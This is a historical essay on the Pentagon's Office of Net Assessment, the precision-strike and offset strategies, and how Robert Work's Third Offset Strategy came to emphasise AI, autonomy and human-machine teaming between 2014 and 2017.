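# The Office of Net Assessment and the Third Offset Strategy's turn to AI

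## Net assessment and precision strike, 1972 to January 2014

The Office of Net Assessment (ONA) is a small office in the US Department of Defense that compares American military power with that of rivals over decades. Andrew Marshall, an analyst from the RAND Corporation research institute, directed it from 1973 to 2015. Under him it became a centre of thinking about guided weapons, the sensors that find their targets and the computers that link the two. The Third Offset Strategy, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work led from 2014 to regain a military advantage over China and Russia, later drew on those ideas. An offset strategy uses an advantage in one area to make up for a rival's strength instead of matching it weapon for weapon. Work counted two earlier American offset strategies, in the 1950s and the 1970s. The third came to emphasise artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy,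 a system's ability to choose and carry out actions towards a goal without step-by-step human direction. The Pentagon has since closed and re-established ONA.

### Steering a long competition

A net assessment compares two sides' military strengths, weaknesses and trends over a long competition. It is called "net" because a figure for one side means little by itself. The threat from a thousand Soviet tanks, for example, depends on what NATO has to stop them. Marshall's staff tried to diagnose where the United States was falling behind, where its rival was weak, and which of these problems and opportunities deserved the Secretary of Defense's immediate attention. They left the choice of remedy to others. Their job differed from that of a forecaster, who tries to predict what will happen, and a budget analyst, who works out which programmes to buy with a given sum.

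Marshall had joined RAND in 1949 and worked briefly for Henry Kissinger on the National Security Council before taking over ONA in October 1973. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2015) argues that most of his formative ideas about the method predate his government service. One of them appears in his 1972 RAND paper, *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*, which treats the rivalry as a long contest and judges American moves by what the Soviets would have to do in response. The United States should steer towards fields where it had lasting strengths and favour moves that were expensive to answer. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin et al., 2021) quotes the aim as being to "induce Soviet costs to rise" and so "complicate Soviet problems in maintaining its competitive position". This works only on a rival who feels obliged to respond, since a Soviet leadership that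 ignored an American programme would have spent nothing to counter it.

### Precision strike and its Soviet readers

By the mid-1970s the Pentagon badly needed a move of this kind. Soviet nuclear forces had grown so much that an American threat to answer an invasion of Western Europe with nuclear weapons was hard to believe, and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had the bigger conventional army. The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 had also shown how fast modern weapons could destroy tanks, with casualties in armoured units reaching 50 per cent.

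The Pentagon's answer was precision strike, which meant finding targets with sensors and hitting them at long range with guided weapons. From the early 1970s its advanced research agency, now called DARPA, sponsored a planning programme on the premise that conventional weapons, if accurate enough, could perform most of the missions then assigned to nuclear ones. The agency also backed anti-armour weapons, infrared sensors in space and stealth aircraft. William Perry, who ran Pentagon research and engineering from 1977 to 1981 and helped to design the strategy, told Congress in 1978 that it would move the competition to an area of "fundamental long-term advantage". The strategy applied Marshall's reasoning to hardware, and Gentile and colleagues count him among the leading members of the group behind it.

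Accuracy matters this much because unguided bombs and shells miss by more the further they travel, so an army must fire many of them to hit a distant target. Half the bombs from an American B-17 in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from the aim point. A guided weapon corrects its course in flight, so it is as accurate at its longest range as at its shortest. Work and Brimley (2014) conclude in *20YY* that a small force can now do what used to take a massed one, because it needs to fire only enough weapons to saturate the defences. They also conclude that, because the shooter can now stay beyond the horizon, someone else has to find the target and pass on its position. Guided weapons therefore developed alongside what Work calls a battle network, the linked sensors, command systems and weapons through which a modern force fights.

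The plan in Europe was to strike behind the front line and destroy the second wave of Soviet armour before it arrived. Soviet officers took the prospect very seriously. *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, a paper from CSBA, a Washington think tank that worked closely with ONA, dates their discussion of a new revolution in warfare to the mid-1970s. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, said in 1984 that the new technology could raise the destructive potential of conventional weapons "by at least an order of magnitude", which would bring them close to weapons of mass destruction in effect. The Soviets used the term "reconnaissance-strike complex" for a system that linked missiles carrying guided submunitions to automated command and to wide-area sensors, such as an American airborne radar that could pick out moving vehicles. Soviet theorists concluded that warning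 time would shrink, that whole countries would become the battlefield, and that quality would now count for more than quantity, which was worrying for an army that relied on numbers.

Marshall noticed the Soviet worry. In a foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), he recalled that the Americans had been building the new systems, while Soviet theorists had been the ones thinking about what the systems meant. ONA concluded that it would be useful to intensify Soviet concern by investing further in them. This applied the 1972 framework, and the Soviet Union did at least feel threatened. Marshall gave no figure for how much the pressure cost the Soviet Union, and American forces never fought the Soviet army that the weapons were meant to stop.

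### The 1992 assessment

In December 1990, with Soviet power waning, Marshall wanted to move beyond the Cold War comparisons that had filled ONA's first two decades. His military assistant, Army lieutenant colonel Andrew Krepinevich, set out to determine whether the Soviet theorists had been right, using panels of experts and a good deal of military history. ONA circulated the resulting assessment in July 1992, and ten years later CSBA, which Krepinevich then directed, published it. Marshall thought it was perhaps the office's best-known assessment, and also an atypical one, because it used very little classified information and contained open speculation about the future.

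Krepinevich began by defining a military-technical revolution as a fundamental change in how wars are fought, which happens when new technology, built into military systems, combines with new operational concepts and new organizations. Technology alone is not enough. In 1940 France and Germany both had tanks, aircraft and radios, but the French had prepared to use theirs to fight as they had in the First World War, only more effectively. Britain had led in mechanized warfare and had some of its best theorists, but could not reorganize its army around their ideas. Such a change may take decades, but it is revolutionary because of its size. Krepinevich thought this one might make forces at least ten times as capable as those of the previous 10 to 20 years.

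Krepinevich judged that the military-technical revolution had reached a stage comparable to the early 1920s. The United States had reconnaissance networks and long-range weapons, and the breakthrough would come when it joined them into a reconnaissance-strike complex of its own. War would then become a competition between "hiders" and "finders", in which anything visible ran a high risk of destruction. A force that won this competition could begin a war by striking the targets an enemy state most depended on, without first defeating the bulk of its army. Tanks, crewed aircraft, big surface ships and large satellites would lose their central place, but Krepinevich did not want to scrap them. A small advanced force could open the way for a larger traditional one, and he pointed out that most German divisions in the blitzkrieg years were not panzer divisions.

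AI does not appear by name in the assessment, but automation and uncrewed systems appear throughout. Krepinevich expected the successful systems of the new era to depend increasingly on automated operations, mainly to save time. Drones would find targets and relay data, and uncrewed systems and long-range missiles might become the "tip of the spear", disabling defences before crewed aircraft went in. He saw robotics as a more distant prospect, one of several technologies that might interrupt or overtake the revolution. He wrote little about machines exercising judgement. He also warned that two equally advanced powers would each gain so much from blinding the other first that their forces might drift into a "hair-trigger" posture, with automated engagements on little notice.

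Krepinevich thought the American lead would not last. Germany and Japan already had the means to compete, and Russia and China might compete fully within twenty years. Germany and Japan never became military rivals, but the prediction about China proved more accurate. Regional powers would not need to catch up. A state that wanted only to keep American forces away could try to deny them the use of space, air and sea, which would cost much less than controlling these itself. Strategists later named this approach anti-access/area denial (A2/AD). Krepinevich's worst case was a "Streetfighter State" with ballistic and cruise missiles, nuclear weapons and commercial satellite links, which would put hostages around its key targets and draw the Americans into a long guerrilla war. An advantage based on one technology was "likely to be ephemeral" against such opponents, but the skill of combining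 many systems would be much harder to copy.

The assessment closes with four issues for Pentagon leaders, and here it is plainly a net assessment and no forecast, because Krepinevich mostly asks questions:

- How could the Pentagon widen its search for new ways of fighting, when American thinking had concentrated on large land-air battles and neglected war at sea, in space and over information?
- How could it get the services to adopt what it found? Earlier innovations had depended on senior officers who protected and promoted the younger ones who took up the cause.
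- Could a purchasing system that demanded precise requirements in advance buy moderate numbers of new weapons just to experiment with them?
- Should the United States develop the new capabilities with its allies, lend them out, or keep a margin over everybody?

In his cover memorandum, which survives in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *The Military-Technical Revolution (MTR)* (1992), Marshall urged the Secretary to read those four pages and asked for a meeting. He wrote that Russia could not compete effectively for a decade or more, and that the Pentagon's first task for the next couple of years was to shrink its forces without wrecking them.

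### The Gulf War as evidence

Many Americans thought the Gulf War had already proved that guided weapons were transforming warfare. Early in 1991 a US-led coalition beat Iraq's army, the fourth largest in the world, within six weeks and with few losses. *The Likely Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs*, a paper that the Pentagon later released, traces the American debate to the success of F-117 and F-111F aircraft in hitting key Iraqi targets with laser-guided bombs. Perry wrote that year of a "revolutionary advance" in military capability. Work and Brimley call the campaign the "defining battle" of the guided-weapons revolution, even though guided weapons made up less than 10 per cent of the munitions the Americans used.

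But Iraq was a weak opponent. Gentile and colleagues cite later research that attributes much of the victory to the Iraqi army's structural failings, the coalition's unity, good leadership and very deep logistics. They also cite analysts who noted that Iraq was nothing like the peer adversary for which the Pentagon had designed these weapons. Krepinevich had partly conceded the point in 1992, noting that the United States had needed nearly six months to connect its systems, that it had struggled to find mobile Scud missile launchers and to judge what its bombs had destroyed, and that the Iraqis had failed to take many simple countermeasures. He saw the war as a glimpse of what such systems could do, comparable to the battle of Cambrai near the end of the First World War.

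The objection looks right about what had been proved. A force with guided weapons and a battle network had routed a force that had neither, which does not show what happens when both sides have them.

### From the 20XX games to *20YY*

ONA took up that question almost at once. In November 1993 Michael Vickers drafted a paper for the office on theatre warfare in 2020 between large states with equally good guided weapons. The paper led to a series of wargames called "Future Warfare 20XX", which ONA sponsored and developed with CSBA between 1995 and 2000. The organizers left the year blank to avoid arguing about dates, though players generally assumed it was between 2025 and 2030.

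The opponent was a "large peer competitor" that the designers modelled on a rising China. It had advanced means of denying the air and sea to American forces, which the American side had to overcome. The fighting extended to space and cyberspace, and uncrewed vehicles with some autonomy operated in the air, on the ground, and on and under the sea. The players and observers concluded that nuclear weapons would keep conventional wars from escalating to the strategic level, that guided weapons favoured the attacker, and that forces would need stealth, in a broad sense, to survive. Games like these cannot show that a future will come about, and the designers had assumed the rival's rough parity. The games were useful because they made officers and analysts work through a war in which the United States had lost its monopoly on precision strike, at a time when that monopoly was nearly complete.

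Work retired as a colonel in 2001 after 27 years as a Marine artillery officer. He joined CSBA after the games had ended and studied them there alongside people from Marshall's circle, including Krepinevich. At CSBA, he argued for better conventional technology and, in two reports with Thomas Ehrhard, for uncrewed combat aircraft that could fly from carriers. As Under Secretary of the Navy from 2009, he pushed for more spending on uncrewed and advanced computing systems. He left in 2013 to run the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, and in January 2014 published *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age* with Shawn Brimley, its director of studies. The title follows on from 20XX and leaves the year blank for the same reason.

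Work and Brimley first argue that guided weapons would spread, partly because they had worked so well. They made up about 30 per cent of the air-to-ground munitions American forces used over Serbia in 1999 and nearly 65 per cent in Iraq in 2003. Weaker opponents responded by hiding, going underground, fighting as insurgents or seeking nuclear weapons, while stronger ones could build guided weapons of their own. China had assembled a land-based reconnaissance-strike complex around ballistic and cruise missiles that could already reach American bases across East Asia. Prices were falling, Russia, China and Iran were exporting the technology, and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, already had guided weapons from Iran. Missile defence was extremely expensive, since each incoming ballistic missile required two interceptors costing $10 million to $15 million each.

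The second step in the argument for robots concerns the budget. Pay and benefits for each American service member had risen 57 per cent between 2001 and 2012. Even if that growth slowed to its historical rate, personnel could take 46 per cent of a flat or falling defence budget by 2021, up from 34 per cent. Crewed ships and aircraft were also becoming more expensive, because surviving against guided weapons required stealth, longer range or stronger defences. American forces would therefore shrink just as missile salvoes made numbers important again. Work and Brimley expected the Pentagon to make up the shortfall with uncrewed systems, which it could build small, deploy in swarms and risk losing.

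This would require machines with more autonomy than remote control allows, because an enemy can jam a radio link and some engagements move too fast for a distant operator. The technology was coming mostly from commercial computing and robotics, where rivals could buy it too. In 2014 Work and Brimley still saw AI as good at narrow tasks and expected people to keep the advantage wherever context and judgement mattered, but they thought humans would have to stay in the loop in fewer cases over time.

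Much of the argument about the spread of guided weapons described things that had already happened, which makes it stronger than the argument about robotics. The robotics argument depends on uncrewed systems staying cheap. If they also need stealth, long range and protected communications to survive, some of the savings disappear and militaries can buy fewer of them.

Krepinevich had made "information dominance", knowing far more than the enemy does, close to a precondition of victory. Work and Brimley departed from him here, rejecting the belief, common in the 1990s, that technology could remove the uncertainty of war or make wars short and clean. They kept the older framework of technology, concepts and organization, and the urgency about starting early. CNAS, which published *20YY*, later called it the "intellectual foundation" of the Third Offset Strategy. That was a generous assessment,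 but Work, the lead author, did return to the Pentagon as Deputy Secretary of Defense within four months of its publication.

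## The 2014 Defense Innovation Initiative and Martinage's report

Work had a name for his programme before he became Deputy Secretary of Defense on 1 May 2014. It came from Paul Kaminski, who had worked for Perry in the 1970s Pentagon and helped lead the development of stealth aircraft. In a talk that appeared on YouTube in January 2014, Kaminski described how the United States had twice used an "offset strategy" against bigger Soviet forces. Work watched the talk and discussed it with Kaminski. He told Gentile and colleagues that it gave him the "hook" he needed. Once he knew the White House intended to nominate him, he consulted Kaminski, Perry and Marshall, who was still running ONA. They confirmed his fear that the United States would soon lose the technological superiority it had enjoyed since the Second World War.

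Greg Grant, one of Work's aides, thought the 1970s appealed to Work because they resembled 2014. The forces that came out of Vietnam had missed a generation of new weapons while the Soviets gained ground, and a decade of fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had left the military in a similar position. Work also learned from the period that change had to come from the top and concentrate on a specific set of military problems. It had to begin with small successes, because Perry could not have ordered the Air Force to drop everything else for guided weapons.

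### The story of the first two offsets

Work's first offset was President Eisenhower's "New Look" of the 1950s. The Soviet Union had nearly three times as many ground troops as the United States and its main allies in Europe, and Eisenhower believed that matching them would cripple the American economy. His administration instead threatened to answer an attack with nuclear strikes at places of its own choosing, possibly including the Soviet and Chinese heartlands. It could make that threat because the Soviets had only about 120 nuclear weapons when the policy took shape, while the Americans were adding several hundred a year. Robert Martinage's *Toward a New Offset Strategy* (2014), a CSBA report, shows that spending reflected the policy, with the Air Force receiving on average 47 per cent of Pentagon funds in the mid-1950s and the Army 22 per cent.

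The second offset was the turn to precision strike in the 1970s. Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, and Perry combined guided weapons and stealth with better sensors, battle management and the military use of space to make up for the Warsaw Pact's numerical advantage over NATO forces of about three to one. Hagel, who was Secretary of Defense and Work's superior, cited both periods as precedents in an article for Defense One (2014).

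This history was partly constructed in hindsight, since nobody in Eisenhower's administration called its policy an offset. The word suits the 1970s better, because Brown wrote in his last annual report that technology could "help offset numerical advantages of an adversary". But Gentile and colleagues point out that no Warsaw Pact invasion ever tested either strategy, so nobody can show that American technology would have stopped one. The New Look also quickly lost credibility. As the Soviet arsenal grew, fewer people believed that a president would start a nuclear war over a limited attack. The Army had reorganized its combat divisions for a nuclear battlefield, with a doctrine that relied on equipment it did not yet have, and it abandoned the new structure by the early 1960s.

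The comparison with 2014 is also imperfect because both earlier strategies compensated for a shortage of troops and tanks, while Work faced a China and Russia that had caught up with the United States in guided weapons and were building battle networks, which were the technology of the second offset. The Army's doctrines of the 1970s and early 1980s had also relied on equipment that already existed or had been proven, whereas Work sought an advantage in technology that was still immature.

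Stephanie O'Sullivan, then the second-ranking official in the office of the Director of National Intelligence, responded to doubts about the history by saying that Work "wanted to inspire people and give them permission to think outside the lines". The "myth" of the first two offsets helped him do that. Gentile and colleagues compare it to the stories combat units tell about their past to build cohesion. This is a fair defence of using the story to get a large bureaucracy to act, but it is not a reason to expect that a third offset would succeed.

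### What Hagel ordered

Work spoke publicly of a "third offset strategy" at the National Defense University in August 2014, and Hagel turned the idea into policy that autumn. On 3 September, in his *"Defense Innovation Days" Opening Keynote* (2014) to defence companies in Rhode Island, Hagel warned that the United States could no longer take its dominance at sea, in the air and in space for granted. He had asked Work to develop a "third, game-changing offset strategy". Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, would revive the Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program, the 1970s effort to find conventional substitutes for nuclear weapons.

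Hagel formally launched the Defense Innovation Initiative on 15 November at the Reagan Library in California. Breaking Defense (2014) reported that he called there for new technologies to preserve American military supremacy for the next 20 years. A memorandum of the same date created the Initiative and put Work in charge. Hagel expected this Pentagon-wide programme to produce the Third Offset Strategy.

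Work and two aides had drawn up five lines of effort for the project in June:

- strategy, which meant treating China and Russia as competitors and possible enemies instead of potential partners;
- new operational concepts from all the services;
- innovation, with the revived research programme at its centre;
- wargaming, to judge what each new technology or concept might be worth;
- information management, which meant choosing which capabilities to reveal for deterrence and which to conceal for use in a war.

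Hagel's memorandum has a different list, which covers leadership development, the research programme, wargaming, operational concepts and business practices, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014). It also asks more parts of the Pentagon to take part. The lines on strategy and information management are missing. Work and others complained that Obama's White House never let the Pentagon call China a potential adversary, which probably explains why the strategy line disappeared. Hagel was blunter in his speeches, naming both China and Russia.

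In the November speech, as AIP reported, Hagel said that the research programme would look for breakthroughs above all in big data, robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization and new manufacturing methods such as 3D printing. His September list had been robotics, advanced computing, miniaturization and 3D printing, so autonomous systems and big data were new. Gentile and colleagues are therefore not quite right that he did not identify any particular technology when he launched the Initiative, though he did not single out one of these fields, and AI was not on either list by name. He put more weight on how the Pentagon used technology, arguing that the critical innovation in both earlier periods had been to combine new systems with new operational concepts.

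Hagel also accepted that the Pentagon no longer controlled the most advanced technology, much of which now came from commercial companies. He promised to seek proposals from firms and universities that did not normally work for the military. He had little new money to offer them, since by his estimate automatic budget cuts could take almost $1 trillion from the Pentagon over ten years.

Work set up two bodies to push the project through. The Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel brought together 15 to 20 senior people every quarter from the services, the regional commands and the intelligence agencies. Work, O'Sullivan and Admiral James Winnefeld, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, chaired it. A working group called the Breakfast Club met twice a month at 8.30 am to draft papers and prepare the panel's agenda. Ylli Bajraktari, another of Work's aides, recalled that at first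 about a third of its members believed in the project, another third attended under orders, and the rest were sceptics who wanted to learn more. Many senior people had heard similar promises in the 1990s and planned to wait this one out. The services feared that paying for new technology would force them to give up brigades, squadrons and ships.

Work later thought that he should have kept to the name "Defense Innovation Initiative", because "offset" had created more resistance for him to overcome. In an early 2015 speech that Small Wars Journal published, he had already suggested that the plural "offset strategies" might be more accurate. War on the Rocks' *More than an Offset* records two complaints about the word: that it implied technology alone decides wars, and that it confused buying equipment with having a strategy. It also points out that the memorandum listed four other areas besides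 the research programme. Work agreed, at least in public. Richmond (2014), reporting for the Pentagon's news service, quotes him as saying that the "first and most important thing is about our people".

### Martinage's report

Hagel had asked for a strategy without describing one. On 27 October 2014, between his two speeches, CSBA published a detailed proposal by Robert Martinage, who came from the same circle as Work. At CSBA, before entering government, Martinage had written up the lessons of the 20XX wargames with Michael Vickers. He was later Deputy Under Secretary of the Navy for most of Work's time as Under Secretary. The report's acknowledgements thank Krepinevich and Thomas Ehrhard, with whom Work had written about uncrewed aircraft for carriers. Martinage offered the report as a starting point for discussion, and it had no official standing.

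Martinage begins with power projection, the ability to send forces to a distant region and fight there. Since the Cold War the United States had done this by moving aircraft, ships and troops to bases and waters close to the enemy. A2/AD weapons now threatened that method in four ways. Ports and airfields near a rival were increasingly open to attack. Rivals could find, track and hit aircraft carriers and other large ships further from the coast. Modern air defences could shoot down aircraft that lacked stealth, and satellites were no longer safe. Martinage thought these weaknesses would make crises less stable and American promises to allies less believable.

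Martinage considered it unaffordable to answer such threats in kind, "missile for missile" and "fighter for fighter". At the prices Work and Brimley had given that January, a defender spends $20 million to $30 million on interceptors for every incoming ballistic missile, so stopping a salvo of 100 would cost $2 billion to $3 billion. A rival that can build a missile for less than $20 million spends less than the defender, even if every missile is stopped. This comparison leaves out the value of the target, and spending $30 million to save an aircraft carrier would be worthwhile. But the rival can add missiles year after year, and the defender has to keep outspending it to keep up. Martinage was warning that rivals could force on the United States the kind of choices that Marshall had wanted to force on the Soviet Union in 1972.

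Part of his answer was to make defence cheaper, with electromagnetic guns and directed-energy weapons such as lasers, starting with carrier groups and outlying bases. But he mainly wanted to change what the United States threatened to do. American deterrence had relied on the promise to arrive in force and reverse an aggressor's gains, as the coalition did in Kuwait in 1991. That promise is weak if the force cannot get there. Martinage proposed to rely more on two other kinds of deterrence:

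- *Deterrence by denial* persuades a rival that an attack would fail. American forces would have to see the attack coming and disrupt it in its opening phase, whether or not they had bases nearby.
- *Deterrence by punishment* persuades a rival that an attack would cost too much. American forces would have to find and destroy things the rival valued, wherever they were and however well it defended them. Martinage took this idea from the New Look, which had also threatened to retaliate somewhere other than the battlefield.

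Punishment is the more doubtful half of the proposal. Eisenhower could threaten the Soviet heartland when the American nuclear arsenal was far larger than the Soviet one. China and Russia can now both answer an attack on their territory with nuclear weapons, so an American president might hesitate to order conventional strikes deep inside either country, and Chinese and Russian leaders might count on that. Martinage states that his strategy is about conventional power projection and would not deal adequately with nuclear threats, insurgencies or proxy wars. That is a reasonable limit for a report, but the strategy would have to work against two nuclear powers. The objection applies less to denial, because the strikes could concentrate on the invading force.

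To carry out both kinds of threat, Martinage looked for fields in which he expected the American lead to last, and chose uncrewed systems and automation, long-range and stealthy air operations, undersea warfare, and the engineering that makes complicated systems work together. He wanted to link them in a "global surveillance and strike" network. In Soviet terms this was a reconnaissance-strike complex, but worldwide and much less dependent on nearby bases and satellites. It could threaten targets in several parts of the world at once, within hours or perhaps minutes of an order. Its main components match the four problems fairly closely.

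| Problem | Main components that address it |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable bases near the rival | A new long-range bomber, bought in larger numbers; uncrewed strike aircraft that can refuel in the air |
| Vulnerable carriers and large ships | More missiles on submarines; weapon pods on the seabed; uncrewed undersea vehicles |
| Air defences that defeat aircraft without stealth | High-altitude surveillance drones and strike drones that can penetrate defended airspace |
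| Vulnerable satellites | Alternatives to GPS; an airborne layer for long-distance communications; weapons that could threaten a rival's satellites in return |

Martinage also proposed using A2/AD against the countries that had developed it. American ground forces would set up local networks of air defences, anti-ship missiles, mines and mobile missile launchers, so that a rival's forces would face the same obstacles that American forces did.

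Automation plays a supporting role in this design. Martinage treats "unmanned systems and automation" as a single field, and the actions he recommends use automation chiefly to keep uncrewed vehicles working further away and for longer, for example through automated aerial refuelling. For undersea vehicles, which are hard to reach by radio, he lists autonomy among the technologies to develop, along with energy storage, navigation and communications. Neither the summary of the report nor its list of recommended actions mentions artificial intelligence, and nothing on the list would have a machine advise a commander. Martinage favours uncrewed systems for their range, endurance and stealth, whereas Work and Brimley had put more weight on cheap machines that the Pentagon could buy in large numbers and risk losing.

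The Pentagon would have to pay for the network while its budget was probably shrinking. Martinage wanted it to redirect some existing projects, hold down personnel and infrastructure costs, and give up older weapons that were likely to lose their value. The services feared such cuts. He thought that even with a prompt start, a first working version would not be ready until the mid-2020s at best, because the deep-strike weapons that planners conceived in the mid-1970s had taken well over a decade to reach the forces. That date depended on the Pentagon, the White House and Congress all keeping to the plan for at least ten years. Brown's projects had survived only because they kept that kind of support through several administrations.

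### ONA's own part

CSBA's proposal and Work's programme both drew a good deal on ideas and people from ONA's circle, but the office had a fairly small part in the Initiative. Marshall advised Work before the launch. Gentile and colleagues found that when Work then needed analysis of which capabilities to develop, he relied mainly on the Pentagon's Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) office. CAPE reviewed ways to counter A2/AD and presented him with choices between specific investments. One idea it explored was creating areas that neither side could enter, much like Martinage's local networks.

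The division of labour suited ONA's diagnostic role. Ashton Carter, who succeeded Hagel in February 2015, confirmed that role in June. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Guidance* (2015), a memorandum to ONA's director, he asked for independent assessments of American military capabilities relative to those of others, and for "unfiltered insights", especially when they challenged his own thinking.

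ONA's clearest formal task in the Initiative was wargaming. Work believed that officers would see the need for new technology more readily if they discovered it for themselves in a game, and he complained in a February 2015 memorandum that the Pentagon's ability to run such games had withered. Defense News' *DoD wargaming push to study tech capabilities* (2015) reported that he divided the games by how far ahead they looked. The services, the regional commands and others would work on games covering the next five years, and the Joint Staff would lead on those looking five to 15 years ahead. ONA would lead on games looking further ahead, studying technology trends and long military competitions, as it had in the 20XX series. It was also one of four offices that decided which games received money from a new fund.

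The near-term games were the easiest for the Pentagon to carry out. Seven years later, CNAS (2022) concluded that the Pentagon's wargaming was largely uncoordinated and focused too little on mid-term and long-term scenarios, including the period Work had asked ONA to lead on.

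## The turn to AI, autonomy and human-machine teaming, 2015 to 2017

Neither of the technology lists that Hagel gave in the autumn of 2014 included AI, but a year later Work was presenting it as the core of the Third Offset Strategy. On 10 September 2015, he told an audience in London that the strategy would rest on "increased human-machine collaboration and combat-teaming", Defense News reported. The general term "human-machine teaming" covers both collaboration, in which a computer helps a person make a decision, and combat teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed systems fight together.

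### Why speed mattered

Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016) records a public event in December 2016 at which Work used Britain's air defences in the Second World War to explain the parts of a battle network. Radar stations and spotters with binoculars formed a sensor grid. Staff in underground command centres, connected by cable and radio, worked out what was happening and gave orders. Fighters, anti-aircraft guns and barrage balloons formed an "effects grid", and a fourth grid handled maintenance. The American networks of the second offset had the same parts, but they covered a whole theatre of war and used guided weapons.

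Work believed that China and Russia now had networks nearly as good as America's. In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), he described what the Pentagon had to offset. Most American combat power was based in the United States, so a rival attacking a neighbour would begin with more forces in place. Both rivals could fire guided weapons about as far as the Americans could. They had also spent heavily on cyber weapons, jamming and ways to attack satellites, which could all break up the American network.

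A force can react slowly if it sees and shoots much further than its enemy, because the enemy cannot hit back. If the two have equal reach, both must react quickly, because whichever finds the other and fires first will destroy some of the sensors and launchers the other needs to fire back. Buying more missiles would help only until the rival bought more too, so Work looked for an advantage in the time between detecting a target and striking it. In a speech at CNAS, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) pointed to eastern Ukraine, where commanders had told the Americans that concentrated artillery fire hit them within minutes of their coming on the radio.

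Work's claim of parity was his own judgement, and his wording varied. In December 2015 he told CNAS that two large states were spending heavily to reach rough parity, and a year later he told Brookings that they had reached it. Gentile and colleagues describe the improvement in Chinese and Russian forces as something American defence planners perceived, and do not examine how far intelligence assessments agreed. The argument for speed applies once a rival can hit back seriously, even without exact parity.

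### The Summer Study on Autonomy

Work told Brookings that the Pentagon had asked the Defense Science Board, which gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, how best to improve the Pentagon's battle network. As he recalled, the Board answered that the United States had to dominate the competition in AI and autonomy above all others. The advice came from the Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), which Kendall had commissioned in November 2014 to identify the scientific, engineering and policy problems holding back the military use of autonomy.

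The Board separated autonomy from automation, in which a system must follow fixed rules. An autonomous system must devise its own courses of action and choose among them. The Board also distinguished autonomy "in motion", meaning robots and vehicles, from autonomy "at rest", meaning software such as planning tools and expert advice systems. Work and Brimley's *20YY* and Martinage's report had dealt mainly with uncrewed vehicles. The Board gave software equal standing, which extended the case for autonomy to military headquarters as well as the machines that carry weapons.

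Much of the Board's evidence came from business. Payment card companies, for example, were checking more than 1,200 transactions a second and identifying fraudulent ones within 10 milliseconds. The Pentagon had bought many uncrewed vehicles over the previous decade, but people still operated the vast majority of them by remote control. The Board expected autonomy to be most valuable where decisions had to be fast, data were plentiful or varied, communications were unreliable, many actions needed coordinating, or the mission was dangerous or very long.

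The Board's recommendations centred on trust. Designers had to make a system reliable for its intended missions, and operators had to be able to tell, while using it, whether it was still working within its competence. The Board therefore wanted new methods of testing and simulation, better protection against cyberattack, a workforce that understood autonomy, and preparations to counter an enemy's autonomous systems. It thought these changes far more important than any single programme, and because budgets were tight it proposed no major new programmes. Instead it recommended ten trial projects, including undersea vehicles to clear mines autonomously and software to quickly extract intelligence from captured phones and computers. It added five harder "stretch problems", including swarms of cheap machines and planning air operations.

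The Board concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value, but conceded that this was difficult to quantify. Work likewise said that the study's members could not prove their belief. Their conclusion was an expert judgement, supported by examples of commercial systems that were not being jammed or shot at. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the study made no specific recommendations on fully autonomous lethal weapons for offensive use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* noted that it did not consider catastrophic failures in any depth.

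Work most probably learned the study's findings directly from the Board in the summer or autumn of 2015. The Board gathered information until August of that year, and Work's London speech followed within weeks. On 7 November 2015 he cited the study by name at the Reagan National Defense Forum, according to Pellerin (2015), a reporter for the Pentagon's news service. The final report is dated June 2016, and Inside Defense (2016) reported its release that August. Gentile and colleagues write that the study "indelibly shaped" Work's thinking, but they place this in their account of June to November 2014. That is too early, since Kendall commissioned the study only at the end of that period. The confusion may have arisen because the co-chairs themselves called it the "2014 Summer Study", or because the Board had published an earlier report on autonomy in 2012.

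Work had been arguing for robots since before he took office, but the study gave him a priority and the authority of a respected committee. He told CNAS that the revived research programme, DARPA's work and an internal review of the Pentagon's spending plans had all led to the same conclusion.

### The five components

At CNAS on 14 December 2015 Work set out five "building blocks" for the strategy, with examples of each:

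- *Learning machines* find patterns in more data than people can read, or respond faster than people can. When a jamming aircraft met an unfamiliar signal, its crew used to report it after landing and wait for specialists to devise a response. Two DARPA programmes aimed to let a machine work one out during the flight.
- *Human-machine collaboration* uses a computer to help a person decide. The F-35 fighter's helmet does this by combining information from all around the aircraft and displaying it to the pilot.
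- *Assisted human operations* give individual soldiers wearable electronics, head-up displays and perhaps exoskeletons. Work compared them to the warning a car gives when it drifts out of its lane. He excluded "enhanced" operations, such as genetically modifying soldiers, which he thought rivals might pursue.
- *Human-machine combat teaming* pairs crewed and uncrewed systems, as the Army did with its Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone. Work expected that a single commander would later direct a whole swarm.
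- *Network-enabled autonomous weapons* exchange information with the rest of the force and can withstand cyber and electronic attack. The Pentagon was modifying its Small Diameter Bomb, for example, to work entirely without GPS.

Work's favourite evidence for human-machine collaboration came from chess. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but in 2005 two amateurs with three personal computers won a tournament against grandmasters and machines. The result shows that people could still add something to the chess programs of 2005, but not that they always will, because the value of a human partner depends on how good the machine is. Unlike chess players, commanders also can't see the whole field or know all the rules.

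The five components were meant to work together on one "learning network". Suppose a group of enemy warships leaves port. A learning machine sorting through satellite images detects the departure and alerts an analyst. The crew of a patrol aircraft sends a drone ahead to identify the ships (combat teaming) and follows the results on head-up displays (assisted operations). At headquarters, software compares ways to attack and a commander chooses one (collaboration). The commander then orders seven network-enabled missiles to attack.

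Work supplied the rest of the example. One of the seven missiles climbs high and observes how the ships defend themselves. If it detects a defence that is not in its library, it reports back, and a learning machine recommends a change. The commander adjusts the plan, and the next seven missiles fly with new software, so the network could improve between salvos.

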